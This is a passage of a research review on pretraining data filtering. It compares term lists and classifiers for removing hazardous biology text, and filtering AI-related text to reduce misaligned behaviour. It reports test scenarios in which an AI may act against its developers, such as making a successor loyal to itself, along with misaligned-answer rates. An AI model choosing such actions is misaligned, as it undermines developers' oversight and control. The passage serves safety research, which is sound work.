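The models in the first two rows saw different amounts of flagged text during annealing, which complicates the main comparison. The list flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents, and the list-only model saw none of them. For the two-stage model, the classifier approved flagged documents equal to 4.40% of the total, and O'Brien and colleagues replaced the ones it rejected with more flagged documents that it had approved. If they replaced them one for one, flagged documents made up 9.36% of that model's annealing text.

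The list-only model was therefore trained on no text with two or more listed terms, while the two-stage model was trained on as much of it as the unfiltered model, but only on approved documents. If the researchers drew the replacements from the same annealing documents, each approved document appeared a little more than twice on average.

More biology text should help a model answer general science questions, which would make two-stage filtering look better than the classifier's decisions alone justify. It could also help the model rule out wrong answers on the proxy questions, which would make two-stage filtering look slightly worse at removing hazardous knowledge.

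The general scores fit this explanation. The two models with two-stage annealing averaged 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for the two with list-only annealing. On MMLU, a broad exam that includes biology and virology, the averages were 44.4% and 43.2%. The choice of pretraining filter changed the general average by only 0.1 points. But LAMBADA accounts for most of the 1.7-point difference, and the experiment can't separate the effect of returning approved documents from that of repeating them.

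A fairer test would give every filtered model the same replacement text. A developer who uses only a term list has no classifier-approved documents, but could add general biology text that contains no listed terms. If that recovered the lost points on MMLU, the drop would be due to too little biology in the training text rather than the loss of the particular papers the list deleted.

### Named entities alongside a classifier

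Chen and colleagues also trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They gave both models in a pair the same number of documents. They replaced the documents removed by filtering with others from a larger pool, so they did not have to repeat any.

The researchers chose a small fine-tuned classifier as their filter and used it to score every document in the corpus. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each reported as ±0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

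That is half the relative reduction O'Brien and colleagues achieved with the list alone, but the difference does not show that a list works better than a classifier, because Chen and colleagues targeted four kinds of weapon instead of biology alone, used different models and questions, and chose a threshold that preserved the model's other abilities. Other thresholds gave different trade-offs between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping harmless science.

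They came closest to testing a term list when they ran their named-entity list, the method that needed the least computing power, in parallel with the classifier. Over a range of thresholds, the combination did not consistently beat the classifier alone. The classifier may already have been catching much of the same text.

This is weak evidence of how well the names would work as a first-pass filter. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 hazardous documents. Adding the list in parallel would change nothing, however many of them contain a listed name, because the classifier already catches them all. But if the list ran first, the classifier would read only the documents that contain a listed name. If 100 of the 1,000 did, the other 900 would stay in the training text. If all 1,000 did, the list would make an excellent first pass.

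The first case seems more likely here, because the researchers designed the list to cover only some kinds of harm. They didn't train a model on text filtered by the names alone, or with the names as a first pass. Their experiment gives a developer who already scans the whole corpus little reason to add a short list of names, but it doesn't show whether to replace the full scan with a broad list followed by a classifier.

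Adding a second stage can make a filter less effective. In another of their tests, they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-scoring method on their labelled examples, as a second step after the small classifier. The resulting models did slightly better on the WMDP questions than models trained with no filter, evidently because the second stage had put back the documents that helped models answer those questions.

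By contrast, the second stage used by O'Brien and colleagues preserved nearly all of the list's effect. They had trained their classifier partly on real web pages, while Chen and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic documents. The low threshold of 0.0105 probably helped too, because the classifier returned a document to the training data only if it rated the document very likely to be harmless.

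### A list alone, for text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* is the other main test of a term list used alone. The researchers filtered text about AI rather than weapons, to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. They deleted every document that their hand-made list flagged, which was 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in the later, higher-quality stage. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

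They tested it on 4,174 invented situations in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. A language model wrote 2,671 of the situations from articles, podcasts and similar sources, and the other 1,503 from textbook chapters. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned, meaning that the chosen action served the AI against its developers' wishes or people's interests. Choosing at random would give 50%.

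| Model | Article questions: unfiltered | Article questions: filtered | Textbook questions: unfiltered | Textbook questions: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.7% | 30.9% | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| Base model, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| After post-training, no description of its role | 34.9% | 30.8% | 29.2% | 24.6% |
| After post-training, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI | 33.5% | 27.7% | 31.3% | 23.1% |

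The list lowered the base model's rate of misaligned answers by 14 to 18 percentage points. Each figure is an average over eight versions of the prompt, with a standard error of one or two points. As with Deep Ignorance, the researchers trained each model only once, but variation between runs would have to be very large to produce such a gap alone.

Filtering made much less difference when combined with other methods. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI lowered the rate far more than filtering did, and filtering then lowered it by only another two to five points. After post-training, filtered and unfiltered models in the table differed by four to eight points. The researchers concluded that filtering was not worth the effort for this purpose if a developer could add good examples instead.

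Filtering again reduced general ability only slightly. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. Together with Deep Ignorance, this suggests that a crude list can remove 8% or 9% of the web documents used to train a model of this size without much effect on broad tests. However, scores on such tests would barely change if a model lost knowledge of a narrow subject, and both studies kept the total amount of training text the same.

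### Fewer bad examples, or less knowledge of AI?

The researchers attribute the result to the model learning from its training text how AIs are expected to behave, so that removing stories of treacherous machines makes it less likely to act treacherously. But their list also removed much ordinary writing about machine learning, so the filtered model may instead have answered differently because it knew little about AI of any kind.

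The filtered model gave fewer misaligned answers. Random guessing from lack of knowledge can't explain this drop, because it would have moved the rate up towards 50%. But a model that knows little about AI might treat these questions as ordinary moral problems and choose whichever action sounds more decent. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that the filtered model probably didn't know the reasons an AI might have for choosing the harmful action.

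A personality test gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers told the base models that they were AI systems, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and its scores were closer to chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the filtered model poorly understood how an AI should behave, even though it had looked better than the unfiltered model on another test.

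Adding stories of misaligned AI to the training text gave mixed results. When the researchers spread the stories throughout training, at about 1% of the text, misaligned answers rose from 44.7% to 50.8% on the article questions, which had supplied the scenarios for the stories. On the textbook questions, the rate hardly changed, from 39.6% to 40.1%. Filtering had changed the textbook rate by 18 points, which is hard to explain if bad examples are the only cause. But when the researchers added the stories only towards the end of training, the textbook rate rose to between 60% and 68%, so stories of bad behaviour can clearly influence a model, at least when it has seen them recently.

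The order of the answers may also have contributed to the gap. The unfiltered model was the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers presented each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. A weaker preference would pull the score towards 50%, making the unfiltered model look more misaligned than it was. This could account for the whole gap only if position determined about 70% of the model's answers, which seems unlikely because most prompts produced a fairly even split between first and second answers.

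A more precise filter could help settle the question. The researchers could run a classifier on the flagged documents, return the neutral ones about AI to the training data and train another model. The loss of bad examples would be the better explanation if misaligned answers stayed near 31%, and the loss of general AI text if they rose back towards 45%. O'Brien and colleagues made the same comparison between single-stage and two-stage filtering for biology.

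The result also complicates their suggestion that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, because choosing a misaligned action is a propensity and filtering reduced it. Adding good examples worked much better, though, which fits their broader point that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

### Later experiments and the missing comparison

*Beyond Data Filtering* argues that developers have to use cheap, imperfect filters such as keyword lists because pretraining corpora are so large that good labels would cost too much. How much a list's errors affect the finished model is therefore an important practical question, but the experiments that followed Deep Ignorance mostly studied other things.

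Rathi and Radford used classifiers to select text, as did *DETER*, so neither study isolates the effect of a rule. *DETER* also leaves open how much classifier errors matter, because it did not vary the classifier's quality. It used the same classifier to sort some of its test documents by subject, so both the filter and that part of the test could miss a kind of medical text that the classifier failed to recognise.

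*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers varied model size and the amount of filtering, then measured how much computing power fine-tuning needed to restore the lost ability. Filtering is already common for such models. For example, the developers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. A rule based on the type of organism is much easier to apply to a sequence database than to the web, where a page about a virus may be a research paper or a notice about washing hands. Success with sequences would therefore be weak evidence that term lists work on text.

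To find out how much recall a first-pass list loses, researchers would need to compare a model trained on text from the two-stage pipeline with one trained on text filtered by applying the same classifier to every document. The classifier threshold and the kind of replacement text would have to be the same for both. A third model, trained on text filtered by the list alone, would show what the classifier adds. At $35,000 a run, training each version three times to measure the variation would cost about $315,000. O'Brien and colleagues have already released their two-stage and list-only models, so a first comparison would take only one more training run, on text filtered by their classifier without the list.
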